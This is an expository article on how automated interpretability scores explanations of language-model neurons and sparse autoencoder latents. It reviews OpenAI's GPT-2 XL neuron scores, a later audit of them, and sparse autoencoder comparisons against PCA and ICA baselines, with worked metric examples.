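# Automated interpretability scores as benchmarks for neurons and dictionary-learning methods

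## How explanations of neurons and dictionary latents are scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what parts of another respond to. An explainer model reads passages that activate some part of a network and writes a short description of what the points of activation have in common. A scorer model then uses only that description to predict where the part will be active in new passages. More accurate predictions give a higher score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 in both roles to study the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

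Automated explanation was first attractive because it could scale. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, people had until then inspected neurons by hand, which is hard to do for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Scoring every explanation also lets researchers average the scores over many parts of a network and compare whether one kind of part is easier to explain than another, or whether one method of dividing up a network scores higher than others. What these averages can show depends a good deal on how researchers produced them.

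### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. Many of those layers contain neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that token, so a passage of thirty tokens gives thirty activations per neuron. A neuron "fires on" the tokens that, in their context, give it a large activation.

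Many neurons have no short description because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. An accurate description of one has to list those kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model at Anthropic that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

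One proposed reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. These directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere. The interference is tolerable as long as the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once, because the network can then usually recover which features produced a given pattern. If the hypothesis is right, a single neuron takes part in many features and is the wrong unit to explain.

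Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example in which polysemanticity lowers a model's loss without superposition. The model has one neuron, either on or off, and its data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce prediction loss therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. This argument, along with failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons, led the group to leave the model unchanged and look for better units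 inside it after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The general name for that search is dictionary learning: rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. The commonest method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the vector of activations on one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers,

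$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i ,$$

and the decoder adds the pieces back up:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets, and each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one. Every index $i$ is one latent (many papers call it a feature), and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. Training pushes down two things at once, the error of the reconstruction and the total amount of latent activity:

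$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}),$$

averaged over tokens. The penalty on the right, known as an L1 penalty, drives most latents to exactly zero on most tokens, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, and their dictionaries for it ranged from 512 latents to 131,072.

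This loss does not measure whether a person can understand a latent. Researchers hope that sparsity will make latents understandable, but a low loss does not guarantee it. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would indicate whether a dictionary was any good, and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. Researchers came to use explanation scores for this purpose.

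Two statistics describe how sparse a dictionary is. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B model with an L0 between 30 and 73, depending on the layer and the dictionary. The firing rate, or density, of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing rates of all latents add up to L0, so the mean firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents with an L0 of 51, the mean is 51/131,000, or roughly one token in 2,600.

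Individual latents differ widely from that mean. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups from their analysis.

### From activations to an average

Neurons, latents and arbitrary directions in activation space all go through the same procedure, so this section calls any of them a "unit". It follows the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues because later work has reused much of it.

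The researchers first ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active. The explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received these passages with the active tokens between delimiters and each activation's strength listed underneath, and was instructed to reply with one concise description. For a latent that fired in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", it wrote that the latent marks prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

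Researchers choose which passages to show the explainer. Bills and colleagues ran their model over 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, according to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Paulo and colleagues compared this method with sampling passages from the whole range of activations. Showing only the top passages tends to produce crisp descriptions of the strongest cases, while sampling the whole range tends to produce descriptions that cover more but are sometimes vague.

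The scorer then uses the description to make predictions about passages that played no part in writing it, and a formula converts these predictions into a score. To compare explanation methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages in which the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 in which it does not.

The last step is to repeat the process for a random sample of units and average their scores. A published average covers only units active enough to score on the text the researchers used, because a unit that hardly ever fires yields no passages to show or to test on. On the 10 million tokens, about 15% of the latents in the larger Gemma dictionary never fired, and some 30% fired no more than 200 times. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment. To reach that number, they had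 to draw 300 candidates from a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M and 2,000 from one for the larger Apertus-8B.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the original test. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values. With $a_{st}$ for the true activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ for the prediction, and bars for means over all tokens, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it as

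$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}} .$$

The sums run over the tokens of all passages pooled together. A perfect simulation scores 1 and an uninformative one scores around 0. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves $r$ unchanged, which is convenient because the scorer has no access to the unit's natural scale. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the scheme of Bills and colleagues as one that sets negative activations to zero, rescales positive ones to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and has the scorer predict on that same scale. If the scorer predicts the same value everywhere, $r$ is undefined because its denominator is zero. Bricken and colleagues entered a score of zero in such cases.

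Which passages go into the sums matters too. OpenAI's practice, top-and-random sampling, mixes those that activate the unit most with others drawn at random.

In detection scoring, the scorer reads whole passages and judges whether the unit fires anywhere in each one. It doesn't have to identify the right token, so the test is cheaper to run and more forgiving. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the method, argued for it in a July 2024 blog post by treating an explanation as a classifier. For example, if a latent fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it catches every true case (high recall) along with many false ones (low precision). The explanation "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall, because it misses the cases after "won't". A fair test has to penalize both mistakes, so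 it needs passages where the unit doesn't fire as well as passages where it does.

The simplest detection score is accuracy, the share of right answers. It misleads when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's test had 50 activating passages and 20 others for each latent, so a scorer that answered "yes" every time would have been right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the two groups separately,

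$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{yes}\mid\text{fires}] + \Pr[\text{no}\mid\text{silent}]\Big),$$

and gives the same scorer 0.5, which is chance.

Some studies use the scorer's confidence $c$ in place of its yes or no and report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage $x$ gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen silent one $y$, with ties counting half:

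$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr[c(x) > c(y)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[c(x) = c(y)] .$$

Random guessing again gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC measures only how well the scorer ranks examples, so it can be high even when the scorer's threshold between "yes" and "no" is poorly chosen.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, marked the active tokens in five, and marked inactive tokens in the other two. Other versions, such as the stored runs Chen analysed, put the wrong marks on passages in which the unit never fires. The formulas are the same as for detection, with "correctly marked" and "wrongly marked" in place of "fires" and "silent".

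### A worked example

A hypothetical latent fires on words for lifting machines, including "hoist" and "crane", but not on "crane" when it means the bird. Every passage given to the explainer contains "crane", and its explanation is "the word 'crane'". The test has eight three-word passages with one token per word, for a total of 24 tokens.

| Passage | True activations | Simulated activations | Detection confidence | Detection answer |
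|---|---|---|---|---|
| tower crane collapsed | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 0.95 | yes |
| dockyard crane swung | 0, 8, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 0.90 | yes |
| rusty hoist jammed | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.30 | no |
| nesting crane called | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 0.85 | yes |
| she boiled rice | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | no |
| trains leave early | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | no |
| rain fell overnight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | no |
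| he sang badly | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | no |

For simulation, the true activations add up to 24, so their mean is 1. The predictions add up to 30, with a mean of 1.25. The products of true and predicted values sum to 10 × 10 + 8 × 10 = 180, and subtracting 24 × 1 × 1.25 = 30 leaves 150 for the top of the fraction. The squared deviations of the true values come to (100 + 64 + 36) − 24 = 176, and those of the predictions to 300 − 37.5 = 262.5. Hence

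$$r = \frac{150}{\sqrt{176 \times 262.5}} \approx 0.70 .$$

For detection, the latent fires in three passages, and the scorer identifies two of them. The latent does not fire in the other five, and the scorer classifies all but the nesting crane correctly. Accuracy is 6/8 = 0.75, and balanced accuracy is ½(2/3 + 4/5) ≈ 0.73. For the AUC, there are 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of an activating and a non-activating passage. The activating passage has the higher confidence in every pair except the hoist and the nesting crane, so the AUC is 14/15 ≈ 0.93.

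The same explanation of the same latent scores 0.70, 0.73, 0.75 or 0.93, depending on the formula. The AUC is so high here because the scorer assigned slightly higher confidence to the hoist than to rice or rain, even though it still answered "no" for the hoist.

### Three things in one number

A better explanation of the same latent is "words for lifting machines". If the scorer then predicts 10 on both machine cranes and on the hoist, and 0 elsewhere, the simulation score rises to 0.98 and balanced accuracy to 1. If a weaker scorer uses the same explanation but also wrongly predicts activation on the nesting crane, the scores drop to 0.83 and 0.90, even though the latent is the same throughout.

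A polysemantic unit could also score 0.70 if it fired at 10 and 8 on the two machine cranes and at 6 on "boiled", but not on the hoist. With the explanation "the word 'crane'", the sums are the same as before. The better explanation also scores 0.70, because it wrongly predicts activation on the hoist and still misses "boiled". The score alone therefore cannot distinguish this polysemantic unit from the clean latent with a careless explanation.

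Real latents behave in much the same way. Paulo and colleagues report one whose detection accuracy was 0.54, barely better than guessing, when the explainer saw passages from the whole activation range and wrote something vague about prepositions and possession. When it saw only the strongest passages, it wrote that the latent is about food, often leftovers, and the accuracy was 0.89. For a latent related to buffers, passages from the whole range gave the better score, 0.93 against 0.74, because the explanation based on the strongest passages left out "buff" and "Buffy". More careful explanation also helps with neurons. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split a neuron's activations into separate meanings, refined an explanation for each, and obtained clearly higher correlations than methods that write one explanation in a single pass.

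An explanation can also fail because it describes a unit's inputs when the unit is easier to explain by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. That effect makes its role clear enough, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6.

Scores also depend on the scorer. EleutherAI gave scorers of different sizes identical explanations and found that size affected both detection and fuzzing scores, although scores from different scorers were correlated. Atkinson and Feucht note that even the best simulator of Bills and colleagues performed worse than humans at the same task. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explainer may misunderstand a concept and still earn a high score if the scorer shares the misunderstanding.

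A low score may come from a unit that has no simple description, a poor explanation of a unit that does have one, or a scorer that could not apply a good explanation. Anyone who uses the average score as a benchmark assumes that it reflects the units. Paulo and colleagues make this assumption when they suggest that the aggregate scores of an autoencoder's explanations can reveal that the autoencoder is of poor quality. Using the same explainer and scorer on both sides of a comparison rules out the crudest errors, but it is enough only if the explainer and scorer handle both kinds of unit equally well, and they may not. For example, an explainer that is better at detecting repeated words than shared contexts will favour whichever dictionary has more latents that respond to repeated words.

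## OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL neurons, 2023

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI released an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Most scores were low. Later that year, a group based mainly at Stanford took 300 of the best-scored explanations and found that many failed on sentences designed to test them.

### What the explainer read

GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the 20 passages that activated the neuron most. *大语言模型的解释*, a Chinese-language walkthrough, reproduces prompts from the paper. The explanation prompt opened with a few worked examples, each containing passages, activations and a researcher's explanation of another real neuron. It then listed the passages for the neuron to be explained, with one token and its activation per line. In one worked example, the text includes "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong", and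 the neuron has an activation of 3 on "together", 7 on "ness" and 1 on "town". The researcher explained that the neuron finds phrases related to community.

The prompt gives activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the largest activation observed for the neuron, so a single extreme value sets the scale. If a neuron once reached 40 but usually fires at around 1, its usual activations appear as zeros, and the explainer has only the rare peaks to describe. When fewer than a fifth of the tokens in a passage had non-zero activations, the prompt listed those tokens a second time, which helped GPT-4 focus on them.

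### Simulation and calibration

The team wanted the scorer, which the paper calls the simulator, to interpret an explanation as an idealised person would. For each token in a test passage, GPT-4 had to give a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers did not use the single number it would have written. They took the probability $p(k)$ that it assigned to each of the eleven possible answers and computed the expected value,

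$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p(k).$$

If GPT-4 gave a 60% chance to 0 and a 40% chance to 10, the simulated activation was 4.

Asking GPT-4 about one token at a time was slow because each token needed its own run, so the team found a way to get all the predictions from one run. In the worked examples, the activation column contained "unknown" up to a random point in the passage and real numbers after it. Because the numbers could start at any token, the researchers could read off GPT-4's probabilities for the numbers at every token in the test passage, even though every entry in that passage's activation column was "unknown".

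The simulated activations lie between 0 and 10, while the real ones can have any scale. The team therefore calibrated the simulation with a linear adjustment. Write $\bar a$ and $\sigma_a$ for the mean and standard deviation of the true activations, $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ for those of the simulated ones, and $r$ for the correlation between the two. The calibrated value is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \bar a + r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}\,(s-\bar s).$$

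This is the least-squares line, so no other shift or rescaling of the predictions gives a smaller squared error. It explains a fraction $r^2$ of the variance in the true activations. The team reported $r$ as the score, but $r^2$ gives a better sense of how much the predictions explain. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.3 to 9%.

### Top-and-random against random-only scoring

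The team computed scores on two kinds of sample. Random-only scoring uses passages drawn at random, so it measures how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activation on ordinary text. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for adding top-and-random scoring. First, neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain almost no activation to predict. Second, a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and the team wanted to know whether its method would work if someone solved that problem. Top-and-random scoring can test this because the passages that activate a neuron most strongly may share one meaning even when the neuron has several.

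Each top-and-random score came from only ten passages, five top-activating and five random, according to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

The choice of sample can greatly affect an explanation's score. Suppose that each of the ten passages has 60 tokens. A neuron fires at 10 on one token in each of the five top passages, and at 2 on ten scattered tokens in the random passages. The explanation covers only the strong activations, so the scorer predicts 10 on those five tokens and 0 on the other 595. The correlation over all ten passages is about 0.96. On the five random passages alone, the scorer predicts 0 everywhere, so the correlation is undefined. If researchers count undefined correlations as zero, the same explanation gets the same score as a useless one.

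Later criticism has focused more on the sample than on the formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity tests on 18 metrics, using neurons and linear probes in vision and language models. Pearson correlation was one of five metrics that passed. Top-and-random sampling failed, and the paper describes it as biased.

### What the scores were

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of all the neurons. OpenAI interpreted such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, and the team also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

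Scores fell in later layers, which OpenAI suggested might be harder to explain. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and OpenAI's paper used that figure as the baseline for its search for higher-scoring directions. An explanation with that score would account for about 2% of the variance in its neuron's activations. Scores also dropped sharply when OpenAI explained neurons in larger models.

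The researchers also compared the explanations with a much simpler predictor, a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token and ignores context. If the table predicts a neuron well, little more than a list of words is needed to explain it. According to the paper's contribution notes, the comparison helped find many neurons that such a list doesn't explain, including some that respond to similes. The table is a useful control for any explanation score, since a unit can score highly just by responding to the same few tokens wherever they appear.

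Some of the shortfall came from the explainer, since GPT-4's explanations were worse than those the team paid contractors to write. Among language models, stronger explainers got higher average scores, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. It also helped to have GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own explanation, and then rewrite the explanation after the team recorded how the neuron responded to the counterexamples.

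In another experiment, OpenAI trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one, and reports that this improved the scores. A sparse activation function may give neurons clearer meanings, but it also makes them activate on fewer tokens, which alone may make them easier or harder to score. The same doubt applies to the similar comparison that researchers later made between neurons and sparse autoencoder latents.

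The public release included the scored simulations and, for each neuron, top-activating passages, samples from several quantiles of its activation range and a fully random sample. According to the project's README as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the team reported in August 2023 that it had run GPT-2 with an optimised version of the GELU activation function instead of the original. In GPT-2 small, the median activation error was 0.009, and the largest 0.1% of errors were above 0.17. The team had added explanations for GPT-2 small in July, using a slightly different method, and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL.

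### Checks against human judgement and ablation

A language model's explanation could score highly because its wording helps the scoring model predict activations, even if it gives a person no understanding of the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht call this possibility steganography. To test for it, OpenAI's team showed contractors the same passages as the scorer, with the activations highlighted in colour, and had them rate and rank five explanations by how well each captured the pattern. GPT-4's explanations tended to be too similar to rank usefully, so the team varied the worked examples in the prompt or had GPT-4 write a numbered list of alternatives. The contractors preferred the explanations with higher scores.

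This supports using the score to choose between explanations of one neuron, but ranking five explanations of the same neuron cannot test whether scores are comparable between different kinds of unit.

The other check was ablation scoring. The team ran GPT-2 XL with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Let $m(x)$ be the model's next-token probabilities on passage $x$, $m_s(x)$ the probabilities with the simulated activations in place, and $m_\mu(x)$ the probabilities with the neuron fixed at its mean. The ablation score is

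$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_s(x)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_\mu(x)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]} ,$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, averaged here over the tokens of a passage. A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron works as well as the real one. A score of 0 means that it does no better than a constant.

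On average, explanations with higher correlation also had higher ablation scores, so the team used correlation, which takes much less compute, for the rest of the paper. The relationship was loose, though, and *大语言模型的解释* reports that a correlation of 0.9 corresponded to an average ablation score of only 0.3 on random passages and 0.6 on top-and-random ones. A simulation that explains 81% of the variance in a neuron's activations can therefore remove less than a third of the disturbance caused by replacing the neuron with a constant.

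### The audit by Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues treated an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings that fit the description and on no others. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron activated on strings that fit its explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and put each into a sentence. To test whether it also activated on other strings, they searched a large corpus for text that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

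They then measured

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\#(\text{fits and fires})}{\#(\text{fits})},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\#(\text{fits and fires})}{\#(\text{fires})} ,$$

counting any activation above zero as firing. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall 0.50. The mean F1 score, which combines the two as their harmonic mean, was 0.56, against zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron, with the explanation "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and a neuron for reflexive pronouns responded to "themselves" but not to "herself".

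The cut-off at zero lowers recall, because even a faint activation on an unrelated word counts against the explanation, although OpenAI had only described high scores as covering top-activating behaviour. But it makes precision easier to achieve, because a faint response to a fitting word counts as a success. Even so, more than a third of the fitting strings produced no positive activation. Fitting a simple linear classifier to each neuron's activation, which lets the cut-off move, raised mean F1 only to 0.60.

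Among these 300 neurons, all of which had scored between 0.8 and 1, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. Within that range, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. The correlation provides little evidence about whether a score of 0.8 is better than one of 0.2, because the sample included no low-scoring neurons.

Huang and colleagues explain with an example how a high score and low precision can go together. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the strings that fit the explanation are wrong. The simulation score will reveal the mistake only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If a share $p$ of passages contains it, the chance of that is

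$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p .$$

If one passage in a thousand is such a passage, the error goes undetected about 99.5% of the time, and the explanation can get a perfect score. Random text is a weak test of precision because it rarely contains the near misses that would show that an explanation is too broad.

Some of the explanations were also ambiguous. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Others have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. The score for such an explanation depends partly on how the scorer interprets it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

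### Whether the neurons carried the concepts

The second half of the audit tested whether the model used these neurons as their explanations suggested. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly and whose answers depended on the concept in question. For example, while the model processes the prompt "The year after 2023 is", they replace a neuron's activation with the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

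Huang and colleagues did this for explanations about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Because a single neuron might have too little influence to show an effect, they swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They ranked the neurons by the GPT-4 score of an explanation that matched the concept, by how well each neuron's activation tracked the relevant tokens in the test inputs, or at random.

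On most tasks, ranking neurons by GPT-4's scores worked about as well as ranking them at random, though it did somewhat better on numbers. Ranking by activation did far better throughout, and in the first layer, its top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect. GPT-2 XL therefore had groups of neurons that carried these concepts, but the explanations did not identify them. Those groups still contained hundreds of neurons, and swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in the expected way on any task tested.

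OpenAI said in its announcement that the method explains a neuron only in terms of the input text, not what the neuron does to the output. A neuron that activates on periods, for example, could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. OpenAI also warned that the explanations describe correlations and could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that some neurons might be impossible to describe briefly. The intervention results therefore confirm a limitation that OpenAI had already acknowledged. The errors in precision are more damaging, because anyone who reads "days of the week" will expect the neuron to fire on Thursday. A score of 0.8 establishes only that GPT-4, given the explanation, could predict much of the rise and fall in activation across ten passages, half of them chosen because the neuron fired strongly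 there.

OpenAI also described its procedure as compute-intensive, and EleutherAI later put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with earlier methods at about $200,000. Researchers still use the basic cycle of explaining, predicting and scoring. They also still use correlation as a metric, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) does in its evaluation with human raters. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* still uses a prompt of tokens paired with activations, and its May 2025 revision includes an instruction to leave out phrases like "phrases related to".

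## Sparse autoencoders against neurons, PCA and ICA in Pythia, 2023

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, released four months after OpenAI's neuron scores, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of score to compare ways of dividing up a network. They reported that autoencoder latents scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and the output of PCA and ICA. The 2024 conference version lists Robert Huben first, so some later papers cite it as Huben and colleagues.

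### The dictionaries and the scoring

The team studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models from EleutherAI. Its main score comparison covered the six layers of Pythia-70M. The team worked mostly on the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. In Pythia-70M, that list has 512 numbers.

The autoencoders used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, so each latent had a single direction for both detecting it and reconstructing the activations. Each training run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors computed on text from the Pile, a large public corpus, and finished in under an hour on one GPU. In the main comparison, each layer's dictionary had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

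The scoring followed OpenAI's top-and-random method, with less text for the explainer and a weaker scorer. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from only five of the 20 most activating fragments, each 64 tokens long. GPT-3.5 did the simulation, which requires probabilities that OpenAI's public interface did not return for GPT-4. Each score used five other top fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all, and the team scored 150 units per method.

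Scores varied widely within a dictionary. The first five latents of layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was explained as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", while the one that scored −0.11 had a vague explanation about actions performed by a subject or object.

### The four baselines

- **The default basis** takes each coordinate as a unit. In the MLP sublayers, the part of each layer that contains the neurons, these units are the neurons themselves. In the residual stream they are just the 512 entries of the list.
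- **Random directions** show what score the procedure gives to units that nobody chose for any reason.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on.
- **Independent component analysis (ICA)** first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated. It then looks for the directions whose values are least like a bell curve. A direction that stays near zero on most tokens and is occasionally very large would qualify.

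Dictionary size does not explain the autoencoders' higher average score. An autoencoder can return more directions than the activations have dimensions, which standard PCA and ICA cannot, but Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for dictionaries of other sizes, including ones with fewer latents than dimensions.

### Results by layer

The paper plots the mean scores with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't tabulate them. In the residual stream, the latents scored clearly higher than the baselines in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they scored only slightly higher than the baselines.

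The intervals can be estimated roughly from the five latents above, whose standard deviation is about 0.28. If that spread is typical, the interval around a mean of 150 scores extends

$$1.96\times\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{150}}\approx 0.045$$

on either side. That covers only the luck of which units the team drew. Another training run, or another explainer, could shift the mean for a whole method by more.

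Cunningham and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Autoencoders may work less well in later layers. The latents there may also be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the explainer was not shown. They give the example of a last-layer latent whose clear role is to promote closing parentheses. These suggestions are reasonable, but they also apply to the baselines. If the explainer's limits can lower scores in layer 5, a gap between methods in layer 1 can partly reflect which patterns are easy for the explainer to describe.

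The team also repeated the scoring using only random fragments. All the scores fell, but the latents still beat the baselines, most clearly in the early layers.

### An earlier run with a different answer

The project published its progress on the Alignment Forum. *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM* described latents from one MLP layer of Pythia-70M. *Really strong features found in residual stream* reported results from the residual stream that had not yet been compared with any baseline. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, from summer 2023, made the comparison for MLP layer 1 and residual stream layer 2, with 40 to 150 units per method.

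In the MLP layer, the latents outscored both neurons and random directions. In the residual stream, their mean top-and-random score was no higher than the default basis's, but they beat every baseline on both top fragments and random fragments when the two were scored separately.

The reversal comes from the way correlation treats a mixture of two groups. Some residual-stream dimensions stay high for a whole fragment, for example in text made up largely of numbers. Suppose that such a dimension averages 8 across the five top fragments and 1 across the five random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each group. A scorer that predicts 10 for every token in the first group and 0 for every token in the second gets

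$$r=\frac{3.5}{\sqrt{3.5^2+2^2}}\approx 0.87,$$

where 3.5 is half the difference between the two averages. Yet the prediction is constant inside each group and tells us nothing about which tokens in a fragment matter. The forum report calls top-and-random scoring potentially "very misleading" for this reason. The paper still used it for the headline comparison, with random-only scores in an appendix.

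The selection of random fragments put the latents at a disadvantage. The team used only fragments in which the unit's activation varied, a rule that excludes few fragments for a direction active on half of all tokens. For a sparse latent, however, every "random" fragment then contains some activation, often in text resembling the top fragments, so the two groups are harder to tell apart. The team also skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the average excludes the rarest latents.

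### Whether PCA and ICA had a fair chance

PCA had as much data as the autoencoders. It had a small advantage in the forum report because the author scored the first units of each method, which for PCA are the directions of largest variance. Only the first 30 or so of the 2,048 PCA directions in the MLP layer tended to be highly interpretable.

ICA had less data than the autoencoders. The forum report fitted it on about 65,000 activation vectors. The paper raised this to roughly 4 million for the residual stream and 1 million for the MLPs, and cites slow convergence as the reason it used no more. One author said in an online discussion of the paper that they had found no working GPU version of ICA, so they used the one in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, on 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders. That ratio fits the MLP figure, but the gap for the residual stream was at most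 about twelvefold, because the autoencoders used a maximum of 50 million vectors.

The author doubted that more data would help ICA much, because ICA cannot learn more directions than there are dimensions, which leaves none for rare features, but allowed that a larger run might beat the reported baseline. The results for small dictionaries weaken this argument, because those dictionaries also had no more directions than dimensions and scored about as well as the large ones.

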